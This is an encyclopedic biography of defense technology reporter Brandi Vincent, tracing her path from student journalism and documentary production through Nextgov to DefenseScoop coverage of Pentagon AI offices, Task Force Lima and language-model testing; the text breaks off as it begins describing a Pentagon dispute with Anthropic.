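# Brandi Vincent: A Career in Defense Technology Reporting, from Nextgov to DefenseScoop

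## Background and early work, to the start at Nextgov

Brandi Vincent is an American journalist in Washington who covers military technology, including the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence, for the news site DefenseScoop. Her author profile there, *Brandi Vincent*, lists her as a Senior Reporter covering disruptive technologies and the policies around them that affect the Pentagon and military personnel. Before her first job in the government technology press, she worked in broadcast and video, where she helped make a documentary film and a political series for Snapchat.

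### The federal technology trade press

Vincent works in the trade press, which serves people who work in a particular field. Her branch of it covers the technology that the US government buys and uses. Its readers are the officials who run agencies' computer systems, the companies that sell to them, congressional staff and policy researchers. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, so a delayed contract or a new chief information officer matters to these readers even when a general newspaper would not report it.

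Much of the reporting therefore begins with documents and events that few outsiders follow, such as budget requests, contract notices and industry conferences. One article in Vincent's archive at Nextgov, her previous employer, covered a "sources sought" notice, which an agency issues to find out which companies could do a job before it opens a competition. The Army wanted software to predict whether hypersonic weapons would survive the weather in a planned test. Contractors can learn of a possible sale from such a story, and other readers get an early look at what the military is trying to build.

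The outlets are usually free to read and earn their money from companies that want to reach government buyers. These companies buy advertisements and sponsor conferences, webcasts and e-books. Officials and company executives speak on the same stage at the events, often with one of the outlet's journalists as moderator. Publishers also sell articles that present a sponsor's view, which they label as sponsored. A company can advertise, sponsor a conference and be the subject of a news story in the same month. Publishers manage that conflict of interest by keeping sales staff apart from the newsroom, but they still depend on the industry their reporters cover.

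Nextgov is an established title in this market. *Nextgov*, a listing on the public-sector jobs site Careers in Government, describes the publication's audience as federal technology decision makers and its mission as leading the national discussion of how technology changes the work of agencies. The description is promotional, but it identifies the intended readers accurately enough. Nextgov's publisher, Government Executive Media Group (now GovExec), grew out of the magazine *Government Executive* and also owns the military news site Defense One. In 2023 GovExec combined Nextgov with FCW, another of its titles, as Nextgov/FCW.

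DefenseScoop belongs to a competitor, Scoop News Group. The company began with FedScoop, a site about technology in federal agencies, then added StateScoop for state and local government, EdScoop for education and CyberScoop for cybersecurity. It started DefenseScoop in 2022 as a separate site for the military. Scoop News Group makes money in much the same way as GovExec, and its conferences include DefenseTalks, which covers defense technology.

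### The Pentagon's AI offices

Two Pentagon offices recur throughout Vincent's coverage of military AI. The older is the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC, which the Department of Defense (DOD) set up in June 2018 to speed the military's adoption of AI. Until then, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had mostly run separate AI projects. The JAIC was meant to build tools that several services could share, and it began with problems such as predicting when helicopter parts would fail and mapping wildfires from aerial video. It also took on much of the Pentagon's work on "responsible AI," which means applying the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020.

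The JAIC soon ran into a data problem, because AI tools for the whole military needed records that sat in separate systems under separate owners. Responsibility was also divided. A chief data officer, a team of software engineers called the Defense Digital Service, and the managers of a large analytics platform, Advana, each worked separately from the JAIC. In December 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a single office above them all, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It opened in February 2022 and reached full operation that June, having absorbed the JAIC. Articles from before 2022 therefore refer to the JAIC and later ones to the CDAO, though much of the staff and work carried over.

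### Education and student reporting

Vincent grew up in Louisiana and studied liberal arts, English and French at the Louisiana Scholars' College, the state's official honors college in the liberal arts and sciences, which is part of Northwestern State University. She then studied journalism at graduate level at the University of Maryland's Philip Merrill College of Journalism. The university's alumni notation for her, "'15", indicates that she graduated in 2015, and her later employers all list a master's degree in journalism.

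The earliest account of Vincent as a working reporter is a short Capital News Service profile from April 2015, when she was still a graduate student. It lists her beat as cybersecurity and politics in Washington and around Maryland. Capital News Service is Merrill College's news agency. Its students do the daily work of statehouse or congressional reporters under professional editors, and other news outlets can publish their stories. The college runs it partly through a bureau in Annapolis, the state capital. Merrill College's *Deborah Barfield Berry* identifies the bureau's present director as a Pulitzer Prize winner and former national correspondent for *USA Today*.

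Her cybersecurity beat is the only part of her student work that clearly foreshadows her later career. Cybersecurity reporting in Washington largely covers federal agencies, their contractors and the committees that oversee them, and Nextgov and DefenseScoop cover the same institutions. She may not yet have intended to specialize in government technology, since her next known jobs were in political video and network news.

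By April 2015 she had also worked at CCTV-America (now CGTN America), the Washington-based channel of the Chinese state broadcaster China Central Television. Capital News Service mentioned the job without giving a title or dates. Her profiles at Nextgov and DefenseScoop omit it.

### *Queen of the Capital*

The same 2015 profile mentioned a documentary in production about drag queens in Washington. An early notice for the project, on the *Josh Davidsburg* page of the documentary filmmakers' site The D-Word, uses almost the same phrase as the profile, "inside the vibrant world of D.C. Drag Queens", and lists "Master's Student Brandi Vincent" as one of four filmmakers. The project became *Queen of the Capital*, a feature-length documentary by Josh Davidsburg, a lecturer at the Merrill College.

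In Baltimore Media Blog's *Q&A*, Davidsburg credits Vincent with the idea for the film. He taught a summer class in which each student had to produce a short documentary about an interesting person. Vincent went to Washington's Pride festival to find a subject, noticed a performer with large, southern-style hair, and asked for a story. She made her final project about the performer, Muffy Blake Stephyns. When the students later asked Davidsburg what he wanted to do with his life, he said he had always wanted to shoot a documentary. Vincent suggested Muffy as the subject and set up the meeting. *Crowning an “Empress”*, from the university's news site Maryland Today, gives a briefer account, which also says that the film grew out of Vincent's class assignment and that she brought the director and his subject together.

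Davidsburg then recruited two more students, Alexander Glass as director of photography and Alanna Delfino as co-producer with Vincent. They began filming in 2014 and spent more than a year following Muffy's campaign to become empress of the Imperial Court of Washington, D.C., a group of drag performers that raises money for charity and elects an emperor and an empress each year. Muffy had a day job at the Department of Labor, and Davidsburg told Maryland Today that many other members also worked for the government. The filmmakers had access to the court's board meetings and balls, and they accompanied Muffy to the office and to New York to buy gowns.

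Finishing the film took much longer than shooting it. The team raised $17,054 for post-production on the crowdfunding site Seed&Spark, listing music licensing, color grading and sound mixing among the costs. The film premiered at the Newseum, a journalism museum in Washington, alongside an exhibit for the 50th anniversary of the 1969 Stonewall protests, which dates the premiere to 2019. According to Merrill College's *Josh Davidsburg*, the film went on to the 2020 Slamdance Film Festival and other festivals around the country.

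Her later employers mention a film without naming it. Nextgov's *Brandi Vincent* describes a "long-form documentary" that she produced before joining the site. CyberScoop's *Brandi Vincent*, a profile from her earlier time at DefenseScoop, uses the same phrase, and her current profile shortens it to "a documentary". The film is probably *Queen of the Capital*, which is feature-length and which she co-produced, but neither outlet confirms this. Davidsburg directed that film and Vincent produced it with Delfino, so if it is the same one, "produced" omits that she shared the credit.

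### Snapchat and NBC

Vincent's first known job after her master's degree was helping to produce *Good Luck America*, a political news series that Snapchat made for its app. The source is the team biographies on the Seed&Spark crowdfunding page for the film *Queen of the Capital*.

*Good Luck America* was Snapchat's attempt to bring political reporting to an audience that used its phones mainly to swap pictures. Its host was Peter Hamby, a former CNN political reporter hired in 2015 to run Snapchat's news content. As Fortune (2017) reported, the show began in January 2016, partly to cover Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and Snapchat announced a second season in March 2017, shortly after Trump took office. By then the parent company had renamed itself Snap and gone public at a valuation of about $25 billion. It called itself a camera company but continued to pay for original journalism.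 Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders, John McCain and Steve Bannon appeared as guests, according to Poynter's *Peter Hamby*, and in 2017 the series won an Edward R. Murrow Award, a broadcast journalism prize, for excellence in innovation.

The award went to the show, and no published account specifies Vincent's part in it. "Helped produce" could mean anything from research and booking guests to editing video. She graduated in 2015, the show started in early 2016, and the crowdfunding campaign ended before the film premiered in 2019, so she worked on the series sometime between those dates.

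Even less is on record about her work at NBC. Nextgov said she helped create news content at "Snapchat and NBC Network", and DefenseScoop says she worked at both as a journalist. Neither outlet names a program, a position or a year. In April 2015, Capital News Service mentioned CCTV-America but not NBC, which suggests that the NBC job came later. DefenseScoop lists her employers as Nextgov, Snapchat and NBC. That order may be reverse chronological, which would put NBC before Snapchat, but a one-sentence biography is weak evidence for a sequence.

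Vincent's next employer was Nextgov, where she moved from video production to daily written reporting, at first mainly on the technology of civilian agencies.

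## Nextgov: from civilian technology to defense, to 2022

Vincent was reporting for Nextgov by early September 2019 and may have joined some months earlier. The earliest sign of her there is an episode of its podcast *Critical Update* about technology at the Department of Agriculture. In the podcast's feed, the episode comes before the preview of the fourth season, which Nextgov (2019) released on September 4.

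*Critical Update* was an interview program about how federal agencies use technology, and most episodes ran 20 to 40 minutes. In one episode, Vincent spoke with Bill Northey, the Agriculture Department's undersecretary for farm production and conservation, about improving its services for farmers. The department had to keep those services running while it introduced new technology, which Northey compared to changing a tire on a car going 70 miles an hour.

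Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Vincent and her colleague Heather Kuldell appeared on a sister podcast, GovExec Daily, to discuss working securely from home, including official advice on telework and on choosing a videoconferencing service. The *Critical Update* feed listed Vincent as a contributor at the time, while her later Nextgov profile credits her with producing the podcast. Raytheon and Booz Allen Hamilton, both large federal contractors, sponsored some episodes, but the listings show no sponsor for those that credit Vincent.

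### Civilian agencies and Congress

Nextgov's publisher also ran Vincent's stories on its other sites, including Route Fifty, for state and local officials, and Government Executive, for federal managers. Much of her reporting on civilian technology is archived on those two sites. Her Route Fifty stories covered a deal worth roughly $10 million between Google and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to improve weather forecasts with AI, and a National Park Service plan to test self-driving shuttles at Yellowstone. Other stories covered efforts to diversify the quantum computing workforce and a National Institute of Standards and Technology tool for judging how well phishing training works.

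Many of her Route Fifty stories covered bills in Congress on subjects such as digital identity checks, blockchain records, electric vehicle chargers and telehealth for rural patients. Most bills never become law, so these stories are a better record of what legislators wanted than of what agencies later did. Government Executive ran her reports on the Federal Aviation Administration's plan to retire a decades-old system that warned pilots of hazardous weather, and on an Education Department investigation of foreign influence at two prominent universities. The department sought records of what the universities had received from four foreign governments and from companies such as Huawei.

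She returned most often to supercomputing. The Energy Department was then building the first American "exascale" machines, which can perform at least a quintillion (a billion billion) calculations a second. Vincent wrote about their schedule and the department's attempts to interest the public in them. The Exascale Computing Project praised one of her October 2020 articles in *Nextgov Article Conveys the Essence, Aims of Exascale Awareness Week* (2020). The project was part of the department's own effort, so its praise shows that she explained the program accurately but is not an independent judgment of her reporting. By 2022 she was covering "Crusher", a test system that had begun running code ahead of Frontier, the full exascale machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

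### Supercomputers and COVID-19

In early 2020, the national laboratories that Nextgov covered for their supercomputers began using them to study the coronavirus. Nextgov ran a series of stories about this work, including an early one on research at Oak Ridge and later ones on Argonne National Laboratory's study of how the virus spreads and on the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. The Energy Department, IBM and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy launched the consortium on March 22, 2020, to give researchers free computing time on machines they could not otherwise have used, or not quickly.

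Researchers in any country could send a proposal through an online portal. A science committee judged its likely impact, and a second committee assigned time on a particular machine to the projects that passed. The reviewers looked for the member whose equipment and expertise best suited the study. A simulation of how a drug molecule binds to the virus might go to a national laboratory, for example, while other projects ran on a company's cloud servers. An executive committee handled organization and policy. The members were all volunteers. Amazon Web Services gave research teams credits for its cloud, and NASA offered staff to help adapt their software to its machines.

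About two weeks after the launch, Nextgov's *White House Expands Coronavirus-Focused Supercomputing Consortium* (2020) reported that the members were offering 30 supercomputers with a combined capacity of more than 400 petaflops, or 400 quadrillion calculations a second. The consortium had matched 15 proposals with computers, and its website listed 11 of them as active projects. Several used machine learning to look for drugs, and one used a NASA machine to identify which patients were at risk of severe lung disease.

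The chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD and a supercomputing center in Wyoming had joined the consortium, which prompted the article. Marc Hamilton, an NVIDIA vice president, told Nextgov that the company's chips supplied about 75% of the consortium's combined capability. The number of matched proposals came from a tweet by Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer. FedScoop, a competing site, also reported the tweet in *Supercomputing consortium adds members as number of coronavirus projects increases, too*.

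Nextgov's much longer July feature, *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020), drew on interviews with officials, member companies and scientists. By July 1 the consortium had received more than 148 proposals, approved 78 and started 68. Its capacity had grown to at least 485 petaflops, and Japan's Fugaku, which had just become the world's fastest supercomputer, was joining. Thomas Cheatham, a professor at the University of Utah, said his team applied on a Sunday in March for computing time to design molecules that might block one of the virus's enzymes, and had approval by Tuesday. He said the immediate access helped as much as the amount of computing time.

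Paul Dabbar, the Energy Department's undersecretary for science, acknowledged in the feature that the government paid for electricity and cooling for the donated time, but called those costs minor compared with the cost of building the machines. About a quarter of the proposals came from outside the United States. Nextgov contrasted that openness with the Trump administration's recent decisions to suspend visas for foreign scholars and to leave the World Health Organization.

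There was still little evidence of success. Officials pointed to the speed of their reviews, the number of projects under way and the cooperation between competing companies. The closest thing to a result was that 27 projects had plans to move into experiments, clinical use or policy. The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium later listed 42 members, 114 projects and 603 petaflops, which also measure size rather than medical benefit.

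Vincent's byline on the April and July articles is unconfirmed, but she did report on the consortium. In *National Labs Pivoted to Help Fight COVID-19. Here's How*, an episode of Nextgov's *Critical Update*, she interviewed Dabbar and IBM's research director, Dario Gil, two of the main sources for the July feature. She also interviewed scientists from Argonne and Sandia national laboratories. The episode covered supercomputers and the laboratories' own work on the virus, including gene editing.

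### The Neal Award and the Paul Miller fellowship

The supercomputer stories, listed as "Federal Supercomputers and the Covid-19 Response," won a Jesse H. Neal Award, a business and trade journalism prize run by the Software & Information Industry Association. They won Best News Coverage among brands with revenue of less than $3 million. The other finalists covered promotional products companies' shift to protective equipment, transit agencies' fight for emergency money, and limits on truckers' working hours. *Restaurant Business* won the news coverage award for mid-sized brands, and *IEEE Spectrum* won the one for large brands.

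SIIA credits the award to Nextgov and its publisher without naming a reporter, as it does for most entries outside the category for a single author's work. Nextgov credits Vincent, whose profile says that she "was awarded" the 2020 prize. Both credits can be correct, because an outlet can enter a reporter's work under its own name. Nextgov's account is good evidence that she was the main reporter on the series, but colleagues may have contributed. The profile omits the revenue class, so a reader could mistake the prize for the only news coverage award that year.

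Vincent was also selected as one of 22 journalists for the 2021 class of the Paul Miller Washington Reporting Fellowship, according to the National Press Foundation's *NPF Names 22 Journalists as 2021 Class of Paul Miller Fellows*. The year-long training program introduces promising young reporters to the city they cover. Fellows meet regulators, lawmakers, policy experts and experienced journalists, and get to know one another. Most of Vincent's class worked for general or political news outlets such as *The New York Times*, CNN, NPR and Politico. She had first reported from Washington as a student six years earlier, but the program gave her contacts well outside the technology press.

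### Responsible AI at the JAIC

By the start of 2021, Vincent was reporting on how the Pentagon planned to apply its ethical principles for AI, a subject she returned to at DefenseScoop. *How the Pentagon's AI Center Aims to Advance 'Responsible AI Literacy'* (Vincent, 2021), published on January 12, described plans for the coming year at the JAIC, then the Pentagon's main AI office. She interviewed Alka Patel, the JAIC's chief of ethics, and Megan Lamberth, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

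The Pentagon had adopted its principles almost a year earlier, and Patel's job was to turn them into ordinary practice. The JAIC had just published a blog post on its progress. It had written a "model card" for one project, a document recording how developers trained a model so that others can trace and check their work. It had set up a department-wide subcommittee that met monthly on policy and begun changing its purchasing procedures to reflect the principles. It had run a pilot course, Responsible AI Champions, in which 15 people from different kinds of jobs learned the principles and looked for ways to use them.

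Patel told Nextgov that a second pilot that spring would extend the course beyond the JAIC to the rest of the department. She wanted a network of "champions" across the military who could advise their colleagues and report what was and was not working, so that later policies could draw on their experience. She described the aim as "muscle memory" and wanted the trainees, who design, buy and use AI systems, to understand how the principles applied to their own roles. The JAIC also planned a strategy and implementation document for the whole department. Patel said the services and other parts of the Pentagon would need freedom to carry it out in their own ways because their resources and working methods differ.

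Much of the article concerned the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. The version for 2021 had become law on January 1, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto. Patel pointed to two provisions:

- Section 233 ordered the defense secretary to create a board of advisers for the JAIC, whose duties would include advice on the ethics of developing and using AI.
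- Section 235 required an assessment of whether the Pentagon was able to buy AI that companies had developed ethically and responsibly.

Lamberth also said the law gave the JAIC authority to make its own purchases, which its leaders had wanted for some time. She expected this to make the office faster and more flexible. The law also moved the JAIC up the chain of command, to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense.

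She called the plans for 2021 "a good start" but expected the JAIC to have difficulty fielding AI quickly and widely while making sure the systems were safe and reliable. She also predicted resistance inside the department, partly because of its size and partly because many of its staff knew little about AI. Patel's training program addressed the lack of knowledge but could do little about the department's size. Lamberth did not think ethics would slow the military's use of AI, and she saw a chance for the Pentagon to lead its allies in setting standards.

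Patel declined to answer two of Vincent's questions. Asked when the department would issue more concrete policies, she said it "would be premature" to discuss the details and promised more in the coming months. She also would not say whether her ethics policy team would grow in 2021, which the JAIC's blog post had also left out. The questions mattered because a training program without binding rules or enough staff might have little effect on which systems the Pentagon bought. Vincent reported the refusals, so her article was more than a summary of the office's announcement. But both of her interviewees supported the JAIC's general approach, and she quoted no one who doubted that the principles would change how the military used AI.

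### Defense Technology Correspondent

Vincent eventually became Nextgov's Defense Technology Correspondent. Her profile gives no date for the change, but most of her last stories there were about the military. By early 2022, she was closely following the Pentagon's AI offices, based on her stories in the archive at Defense One, the publisher's military site. She reported on two memos that set out the goals of the JAIC's successor, the CDAO, and on an operating system that the JAIC hoped would bring AI to the battlefield faster. She also covered a proposal in Congress to make the department share more of its data with AI developers.

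The Pentagon's attempt to buy cloud computing for the whole department was another running story. The Pentagon had abandoned an earlier contract, known as JEDI, and invited Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle to bid for a replacement worth $9 billion. In spring 2022, Vincent and Lauren C. Williams reported that the award was late again because officials had underestimated how long it would take to review four proposals. Nextgov, Defense One and Government Executive ran the story. Vincent followed it with an article on the program's history of delays, in which one official warned that each new delay should alarm anyone concerned about competition with China.

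After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, her coverage of computers and networks included the war. She reported that a Ukrainian cyber official had described at least four kinds of malware aimed at critical infrastructure and humanitarian aid, and that Republican senators had asked the Biden administration to share more intelligence with Ukraine. In another story, Pentagon technology officials asked whether their own forces were ready for a similar fight. For Defense One, she asked whether a Russian hack of an American satellite would be an act of war. US officials declined to match a Russian official's warnings on the subject.

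She still covered some civilian subjects in her last stories at Nextgov, including an AI program on the International Space Station that checked astronauts' gloves for damage, a bill on opioid sales through the dark web, and a proposed budget increase of nearly 800% for the Office of Space Commerce. The White House proposed that increase in its fiscal 2023 budget request, published in late March 2022, so she was still at Nextgov that spring. Pictures in her early FedScoop archive date from May and June 2022, so she had probably moved to its publisher, Scoop News Group, by then.

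## DefenseScoop, 2022 to 2024: the Pentagon beat and generative AI

Vincent left Nextgov in the spring of 2022 and probably spent that summer writing for FedScoop, because her new employer, Scoop News Group, had not yet opened its defense site. The company launched DefenseScoop on September 13 and named Vincent and Mark Pomerleau as the founding team's two defense reporters (Scoop News Group, 2022). Jon Harper was managing editor, and Billy Mitchell, FedScoop's editor-in-chief, took the same role at the new site. The company's founder, Goldy Kamali, said the launch followed three years of preparation, so she may have hired Vincent with DefenseScoop in mind.

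### The Pentagon beat

In its first profile of Vincent, FedScoop described her subject as emerging and disruptive technologies, and the policies around them, across "the Defense landscape". By autumn 2023, DefenseScoop was calling her its "Pentagon correspondent", as it did at the foot of *What was different about the latest Advanced Naval Technology Exercise* (2023). It later changed her title to Senior Reporter.

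The beat overlapped heavily with her last work at Nextgov. In her first months at DefenseScoop, she wrote about the military uses of the first American exascale supercomputer, a NATO strategy for autonomous weapons, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks's deadline for Pentagon offices to name data chiefs. At the end of 2022 she reviewed the first year of the CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office. Her subjects in 2023 included a package of Senate AI amendments and a warning from the head of US Southern Command about Chinese technology in Latin America. By July 2024 she was also covering NATO's cyber defense plans and a project at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to limit the unintended consequences of AI.

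Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images in response to a prompt, became a large part of the beat in 2023. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made the technology familiar to the public, and military staff were starting to try it before the Pentagon had rules for its use.

### Task Force Lima

In August 2023, Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to work out how the military should use generative AI, and gave it 18 months. Vincent followed the task force closely, and DefenseScoop lists five articles under her byline from September 2023 to April 2024 that mention its commander, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo.

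The earliest, DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD's vision* (2023), came out on September 27 and drew on an interview with Lugo, a supply officer who had written code since high school. He described the mission much as the CDAO had when it announced the task force, but he also gave new details about his plans. His team would first find out what the rest of the department was already doing with the technology. It also wanted companies and universities to help with weaknesses such as "hallucinations", in which a language model makes up facts. More than 220 people had registered for an event on these problems, which opened the day Vincent's article appeared.

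Lugo would not commit the Pentagon to using generative AI widely. "Our mind is not necessarily made up yet," he told Vincent. The department had not decided whether to build its own models and was meanwhile running existing ones in isolation from outside networks.

Vincent interviewed him again for DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases for DOD*, published on November 6. Offices across the military had sent the task force about 180 possible uses, and Lugo explained how it would handle them:

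- In the "learn" phase, the team collected the ideas and found out which units had already started work.
- In the "accelerate" phase, it would join some of those units' projects and develop tests and ways to reduce risk.
- In the "guide" phase, it would send its results to a CDAO council, which could turn them into policy.

The team also had to decide when a model was good enough for a particular job, so it planned to set a minimum standard for each task, such as summarizing documents, and rate models against it. Lugo compared this to self-driving cars, which can be ready for some road conditions but not others. One project already under way let staff ask questions about personnel policies instead of searching the documents.

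The article also cited a press briefing the week before, where Hicks said most commercial systems built on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles for AI, although some might help with debugging software or analyzing battle damage. Vincent reported that Lugo had a core team of only about 15 people and no authority to issue policy himself. The Space Force had just told its staff to temporarily stop using web-based tools such as ChatGPT because of data security concerns. Lugo said he had known about the order in advance and saw no reason to change it.

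Three days later, Vincent reported that Pentagon leaders had issued interim guidance on generative AI, which was not available to the public. Unnamed sources had told her about it, and a CDAO spokesperson then summarized it for her by email. Her DefenseScoop article, *New interim DOD guidance 'delves into the risks' of generative AI*, quoted the spokesperson on four of its points. The guidance told military organizations to document and manage the risks of each use rather than ban the tools outright. It prohibited staff from entering classified or controlled information into public tools and allowed them to enter only material approved for public release. Staff remained accountable for any decision they made with AI's help, and the guidance encouraged them to label documents they had written with AI.

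This was probably her most useful Task Force Lima story for outsiders, since the rules covered the whole department. The Mack Institute, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, later cited the story in a report. But Vincent apparently did not see the guidance, so her readers had to rely on the CDAO's account of it.

In February 2024 she reported that the CDAO was writing a guide to classifying information connected with language models. Her next major article on the task force, DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, followed on April 2. It grew out of a public discussion a week earlier at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). Vincent afterwards interviewed the two speakers, Lugo and Colonel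 Matthew Strohmeyer, the head of the CDAO's experiments in linking the armed services' data and command systems.

Their subject was a "sandbox", a secure computing space where staff could try approved AI tools on real military data. Lugo compared the outside world to the wild and the Pentagon to a zoo, with the sandboxes as its cages. The plan was already public, although DefenseScoop called the article an exclusive preview. Lugo had discussed it at a CDAO symposium that February, and GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon* had reported that the sandbox would open within 30 days. In April he told Vincent only that it was coming "soon". Her article added that the money would come from a new CDAO budget line called Alpha-I, and that the task force now had nearly 230 possible uses to consider.

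Lugo also told her he was concerned about how junior officers would become experts. They do so partly through slow work, such as reading and summarizing thousands of documents. If software did that work, he asked, would the military still have experts in a generation or two who could check the results? He also said that AI-written code was in use somewhere in the department, but he wouldn't tell her where.

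Because Vincent kept returning to Lugo, readers could see the number of proposed uses grow and the sandbox's schedule slip. The drawback was that he dominated her coverage. None of these four articles quoted an independent critic, or a service member who had tried the tools and found them inadequate.

The Pentagon closed Task Force Lima in December 2024, about two months before its 18 months were up. The CDAO summarized the task force's work in the *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). It set up a successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology. According to the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the new group prioritized pilot projects in the areas the task force had identified. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the group's deputy director,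 Jon Elliott, called it the "natural evolution" of Task Force Lima. ExecutiveGov reported that in January 2026 the Space Force, which had told its staff to stop using ChatGPT in 2023, made the Pentagon's GenAI.mil its default generative AI platform.

### Scale AI and the testing of language models

The task force needed a way to tell whether a language model was reliable. Vincent reported in *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating large language models* (DefenseScoop, February 20, 2024) that the CDAO had given a one-year contract for this work to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies data for training and testing AI.

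She first explained how testers evaluate a simpler system, such as one that recognizes cats and dogs. They hold back some pictures during training, then show them to the finished system and count its mistakes. A language model is harder to grade because a question can have many acceptable answers. The model might answer the same question accurately five times, but with differences in wording that change the meaning.

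Scale AI's solution was to build "holdout datasets" of prompts and good responses with help from people inside the Pentagon. Several layers of reviewers would check that each response was as good as one from a competent person in the military. Testers could then compare a model's answers with these responses and would record the results in model cards, a kind of document the JAIC had been developing when Vincent wrote about it in 2021. The CDAO wanted models to eventually alert officials when they were being used on subjects outside their tests.

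The article relied on a statement that Scale AI had "shared exclusively" with DefenseScoop, but any exclusivity was brief. Scale AI issued its own press release with some of the same wording, and C4ISRNET's *Scale AI to evaluate large language models for Pentagon* (2024) covered the contract the same day. Vincent's explanation of the method was more valuable than the announcement, but she quoted only one person by name, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. She listed OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the company's partners without discussing whether it could test their models impartially.

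The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs* later called the collaboration promising, but found "critical policy gaps" and urged the Pentagon to make such benchmarks a formal part of its testing. By March 2025, Scale AI, which had helped the Pentagon judge AI models, was also supplying it with AI through Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit program to bring AI into military planning (The Washington Times, 2025).

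### A change of leadership at the CDAO

In March 2024 Vincent's DefenseScoop article *Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first-ever Chief Digital and AI Officer, to depart* broke the news that Martell, the CDAO's first permanent chief, was leaving. For the article, several current and former officials told her anonymously that his exit was "imminent". A CDAO spokesperson then confirmed that Radha Plumb, a senior Pentagon acquisition official, would replace him, and Martell gave Vincent a statement.

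The Pentagon announced the change that same Thursday. Nextgov, Vincent's former employer, covered the announcement in *Pentagon names new top official for digital and AI* (2024), while Breaking Defense's *Radha Plumb named new Pentagon CDAO as Martell exits in April* credited DefenseScoop with reporting the departure first. Her lead was only a few hours, but it showed that people inside the CDAO trusted her with information before its official release.

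Martell had come from the ride-hailing company Lyft two years earlier. As chief, he mainly argued that the Pentagon had to organize its data before AI could be of much use, and Vincent quoted him saying so at a media roundtable that February. She credited him with a new data and AI strategy and with a first working version of the Pentagon's system for sharing data among the services. She also wrote that his tenure had involved "some controversy" but did not say what it was, and she cited anonymous sources only as evidence that he was leaving. The article was therefore stronger as news than as an assessment of his two years.

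Plumb gave her first keynote as chief at DefenseTalks, DefenseScoop's own conference, where she announced that she was bringing in a new leadership team. Shortly afterwards, a CDAO spokesperson gave the site an exclusive list of the four new leaders, who came from the State Department, Naval Special Warfare, the Army and the Atlantic Council think tank. Vincent's article, *Pentagon's new CDAO unveils fresh hires on her leadership team*, described their jobs and backgrounds but quoted only Plumb. The conference had brought DefenseScoop a story, though a fairly minor one based on what the office chose to release.

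The CDAO later lost some of its independence when the Pentagon placed it under the undersecretary for research and engineering in August 2025. Vincent (2025) wrote in *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* that the change had raised questions about the department's path on AI.

### Reporting from Mississippi and abroad

Vincent was in Mississippi when her first Task Force Lima article appeared. DefenseScoop told its followers on September 26, 2023, that she was spending the week there to visit NASA's Stennis Space Center, attend the OCEANS 2023 ocean technology conference and watch the Advanced Naval Technology Exercise. The conference's organizers said the Navy and its partners use these exercises to try out new technology in realistic missions.

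Vincent reported from the exercise's exhibition day in Gulfport on September 28 and took the photograph that ran with her article. The displays included the weather forecasting that had supported the recovery of NASA's Orion capsule after its flight around the Moon, and a project to put 15 ocean buoys in the Arctic. Rear Admiral Ronald Piret, who led the Navy's meteorology and oceanography command, told her the buoy project had begun with a connection made at an earlier exercise. He also said this exercise had more updates on continuing research and fewer live demonstrations. Piret, whose command hosted the event, was the only person she quoted.

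In 2024 she also traveled with Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. That September she reported from London, where he met his British and Australian counterparts to discuss AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership. In November, DefenseScoop posted updates from his visits to Australia and the Philippines and directed readers to her coverage.

### The Defence Media Awards

Vincent won Best New Journalist at the 2024 Defence Media Awards, according to her DefenseScoop profile, which does not name the winning work. The organizer had scheduled the ceremony for October 13, 2024, at the National Press Club in Washington. Its page on the previous year's awards gives no judging criteria for any category.

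She had earlier been a finalist in three categories, according to Defence Media Dinner's *The 2023 Defence Media Awards* (2023). One was Best Young Journalist, which her colleague Pomerleau won and which may be an earlier name for the 2024 category. The other two recognized her profile of the Space Force's chief, General Chance Saltzman, and her story about how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was using AI and helping to combat illegal fishing. Military contractors sponsored most of the 2023 categories. The ammunition maker Nammo sponsored Best Young Journalist, and L3Harris, a large supplier of military electronics, sponsored the technology prize.

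## DefenseScoop, 2025 to 2026: AI disputes, a wider beat and public appearances

A June 11, 2025 conference agenda from DefenseScoop's publisher, Scoop News Group, listed Vincent as Pentagon Correspondent. By December 4, her DefenseScoop profile listed her as Senior Reporter. She continued to cover the Pentagon's use of AI, and in 2026 several of her main stories were about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude.

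### The dispute with Anthropic

In summer 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for "frontier" AI, the most advanced models. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model to run on classified government networks, through a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and the software contractor Palantir. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack targets without human intervention.

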